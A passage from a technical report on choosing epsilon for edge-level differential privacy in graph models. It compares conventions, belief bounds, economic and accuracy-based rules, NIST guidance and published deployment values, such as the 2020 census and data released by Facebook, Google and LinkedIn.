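**Fixed conventions.** The simplest way to choose epsilon is to use a customary value. Research papers often treat 1 as a reference value, and Desfontaines reports that Microsoft appears to use 4 as a standard across machine learning projects, for each user's data over six months. A convention is easy to enforce and prevents anyone from quietly raising epsilon for one project, but it ignores what the data are about. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, found that earlier work used values from 0.01 to 7, often without explaining the choice. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) quotes interviews by Dwork and co-authors in which some practitioners admitted that their choice was completely arbitrary.

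**Limits on belief.** Lee and Clifton (2011), in *How Much Is Enough*, proposed working backwards from what an attacker may conclude, as steps 2 and 3 do. In their example, a school has four students, one of whom is on academic probation. The school publishes the noisy average number of absence days of the other three. The attacker knows everyone's absences but not who is missing from the average, and so starts with a probability of 1/4 for each student. To keep the attacker's probability for any student at or below $p$, with $n$ students, Lee and Clifton derive

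$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\Delta f}{\Delta v}\,\ln\frac{(n-1)\,p}{1-p},$$

where $\Delta f$ is the sensitivity of the published statistic and $\Delta v$ is the largest difference between its values in the cases the attacker considers possible. With p = 1/3, the formula gives an epsilon of 0.38 for average absences and 0.34 for the average school year. For the median number of absences it gives 1.62, and a more exact calculation allows 2.78.

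The logarithm is the odds formula for an attacker who starts with a probability of 1/n. It gives 1.0 for n = 2 and p = 73%, and 3.0 for n = 1,000 and p = 2%, the same values as before. The fraction in front allows a larger epsilon when the real data can't produce the worst case, so the right epsilon depends on the data and the question. Lee and Clifton conclude that choosing epsilon may be as hard as designing the mechanism. For a graph, an epsilon computed from the true friendships would itself reveal something about them. The odds formula avoids this problem by leaving the fraction out.

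**Economic models.** Hsu and colleagues choose epsilon by balancing an analyst's interest in accurate results against a possible participant's decision about whether to contribute data. A simplified version for links uses the fact that, when delta is 0, including a friendship can multiply the probability of any consequence by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Suppose that, even without their friendship in the data, two friends face a one in 10,000 chance that somebody acts on the belief that they are friends, which would cost them $1,000. The expected harm is $0.10, and including the friendship adds at most $0.10 × ($e^{\varepsilon}$ − 1). If the company will pay up to $20,000 to compensate for all 50,000 friendships, or $0.40 each, epsilon can be at most ln 5, or about 1.6.

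This makes the company state what it thinks a leak costs. However, the average understates the loss to the people who would be hurt most, such as a journalist's source. The rule also permits the weakest protection for the links that outsiders are least likely to guess. If the original chance is one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the same $20,000 allows an epsilon of 6.

*Differential Privacy: An Estimation Theory-Based Method for Choosing Epsilon* (2015) derives epsilon from the width and confidence level of the interval an analyst wants. For the friendship count, being within 100 of the true value 95% of the time requires an epsilon of only 0.03. The method works well for simple statistics, but it sets no upper limit, so it returns an epsilon of 20 if the accuracy target requires it.

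The census is the best-documented example of a choice driven by accuracy. The Census Bureau wanted the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population to change by no more than five percentage points in at least 95% of areas. A search on the 2010 data found that ρ = 1.095, or an epsilon of about 11, was enough. After other users of the data asked for more accuracy, the Bureau raised ρ to 2.63. The Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics; July 1 Webinar* (2021) reports that a committee set the final epsilon of 19.61 and that most of the increase went to population totals and to race by ethnicity.

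A company can also raise epsilon until known attacks begin to work and stop just below that point. The *LinkTeller* experiments suggest a limit of about 5 for noise added to the graph, since the defences did not always stop the attack above that. The limit found this way depends on which attacks the company tries. At epsilon = 5, a 50% suspicion can still rise to 99.3%, and an experiment that measures precision over a whole group of users does not test that case. Attacks are more useful for checking an epsilon the company has already chosen, because a successful attack is a good reason to lower it.

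On the example network, these rules give very different answers:

| Rule | Epsilon |
|---|---|
| At most 73% belief in a suspected friendship | 1.0 |
| Convention | 1 |
| At most $20,000 of expected harm | 1.6 |
| At most 2% belief for a random pair | 3.0 |
| Attacks on noisy graphs begin to work | about 5 |

The rules disagree mostly because they consider different pairs of people. Those based on average pairs allow an epsilon of 3 or more, and the one based on a suspected pair allows 1. A company whose network contains sensitive relationships has little reason to prefer the rules based on average pairs.

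### Official guidance

The main official document is NIST Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, March 2025). It doesn't settle how to choose epsilon. *NIST Finalizes Guidelines for Evaluating 'Differential Privacy' Guarantees to De-Identify Data* (2025) quotes one of the people behind the guide: "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness." According to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the software vendor Captain Compliance, the guide calls setting these parameters an open research question and warns that values above about 10 may not give meaningful protection, especially to people with unusual data. By the odds formula, a limit of 10 would be far too loose for the example network.

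The NIST (2023) draft guide is more helpful for judging a privacy claim than for choosing epsilon. It arranges the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid, with epsilon and the protected unit at the top, the algorithms and their correctness below them, and data collection and access control at the bottom. Each level depends on the ones below it, so no epsilon protects friendships if someone steals the raw data. NIST describes the draft as a first step towards a standard and says that the standard should prescribe parameter settings.

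### Values in use

Desfontaines' list gives the epsilon and protected unit of many public deployments. These are some of the values:

| Release | Protected unit | Epsilon | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 US census, redistricting data | One person's record | 19.61 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Facebook URL data | All of a user's actions of one type, for 99% of users | 0.41 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Google urban mobility data | Whether a user travelled from one area to another in a given week | 0.66 | 2.1 × 10⁻²⁹ |
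| LinkedIn report on who is hiring | One change of job | 14.4 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| LinkedIn audience statistics | One user, per month and per analyst | 34.9 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Google Community Mobility Reports | One user's data for one day | 2.64 | 0 |
| Microsoft US broadband data | One user | 0.2 | 0 |

The epsilons can't be ranked without knowing the unit each one protects. The Google trip data have a smaller epsilon than the mobility reports, but they protect one trip between two areas, while the reports protect a whole day. The original paper on the trip data didn't state the unit clearly, and it needed a published clarification after other researchers pointed out that readers could mistake its guarantee for a user-level one.

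Even one release can protect different secrets to different degrees. In the census redistricting data, most of the budget went to large areas, and only 4% of the ρ for people went to individual blocks. Protection against someone who knows a person's group of blocks and wants to find the exact block depends mainly on that 4%. By the Rényi formula, it corresponds to an epsilon of about 3.2, much less than 19.61. But the redistricting data are only one of six releases from the 2020 census in the list. The ρ values of all six add up to 55.4, or an epsilon of about 106 at delta = 10⁻⁵. This upper limit is too high to guarantee useful protection against a determined attacker, although the real leak may be far smaller.

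The protection for the Facebook data is the closest of these to edge-level privacy. The data cover about 38 million web addresses and count how many people viewed, shared or reacted to each one. Each action connects a person to a web page, so it is an edge in a graph of people and pages. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* calls the protection action-level privacy and promises users plausible deniability about any action in the dataset. It says the noise also gives some protection to a user as a whole.

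Facebook set the noise so that, for each type of action, 99% of users have an epsilon of 0.41 for all their actions together. A graph learning project could similarly set its noise to protect all the friendships of 99% of people. If friendships in the example network were random, 99% of people would have at most 18 friends. With Gaussian noise on sums over friends, protecting all 18 friendships at once takes 13 times as much noise as protecting one, or three times as much if nobody else can see anything computed from the person's own sum. Facebook's counts resemble this second case, because a user's actions add to the totals of many different pages and Facebook publishes no total for the user.

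According to Desfontaines, Facebook used differential privacy to drop addresses with too few shares and to find the 99% threshold for its release, but didn't publish the privacy budget for either step. Both steps use budget for tuning, as the two counts in the example do.

The Facebook URLs dataset uses differential privacy partly for legal reasons. In *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, King and Persily say they expected vetting of researchers and audits to be enough, but after more than a year of discussion, only differential privacy satisfied Facebook's reading of privacy law. They call differential privacy "a technological solution to a political problem" and concede that the noise makes most findings less certain and may rule out some valid questions about small groups.

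The LinkedIn hiring report shows how epsilon adds up over repeated releases. Each monthly report covers three months of data, so one job change appears in three reports, for a total epsilon of 14.4, three times the value in LinkedIn's paper. A second report, on which jobs are available, uses the same events and adds another 14.4.

Desfontaines lists no graph neural network (GNN), so there is no record there of what edge-level epsilon a company has accepted for one. The closest entries are Google's models that suggest the next word on a phone keyboard, with epsilons from 0.69 to 10.61 depending on the language. Desfontaines expects the list to be incomplete, and a company could use a private GNN internally without announcing it. The epsilons in research papers, usually between 1 and 8, come from experiments on public datasets.

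### What a published claim must state

NIST wrote its guidelines to help organisations judge claims such as a vendor's promise that its software makes it impossible to identify anyone in a database. An edge-level claim needs the same scrutiny. The table gives the necessary items for the company's model.

| Item | Statement for the example |
|---|---|
| Protected unit | One mutual friendship, added or removed |
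| Epsilon | 1 in total, of which 0.9 is for the stored numbers and 0.1 for two counts used in tuning |
| Delta | 0 |
| Accounting | Simple addition. For all the friendships of someone with 20 friends, epsilon is 20 |
| Number of releases | One a year. Monthly retraining uses only the stored numbers. After five years, the total for a lasting friendship is 5 |
| Tuning | The two counts. The company chose no other setting by looking at the friendships |
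| Treated as public | Who is in the network, their features and their subscription records |
| What the guarantee covers | The stored numbers, the model's weights and all its predictions |
| Who holds the true friendships | The company |

Organisations most often leave out information other than the numbers. Of the 12 experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard*, seven said that people overlook the protected unit. One pointed out that releases rarely disclose how the total divides into smaller budgets, a division that explains the difference between 3.2 and 19.61 in the census. Some experts also worried that organisations would use accuracy figures to persuade people to give up privacy. That is a reason to publish the edge-free baseline's accuracy next to the private model's, so that readers can see how much accuracy the model gained by using the private edges. In the example, the gain was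 six points.

A privacy claim with a nonzero delta should include an explanation of delta in words. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that people often misinterpret delta.

The list of public data needs the most care. In the example, the marketing partner receives a prediction of how likely each user is to cancel. A sentence such as "we protect your connections with differential privacy" is true of the example model, but a user could easily take it to mean that the partner can't learn who is likely to cancel.
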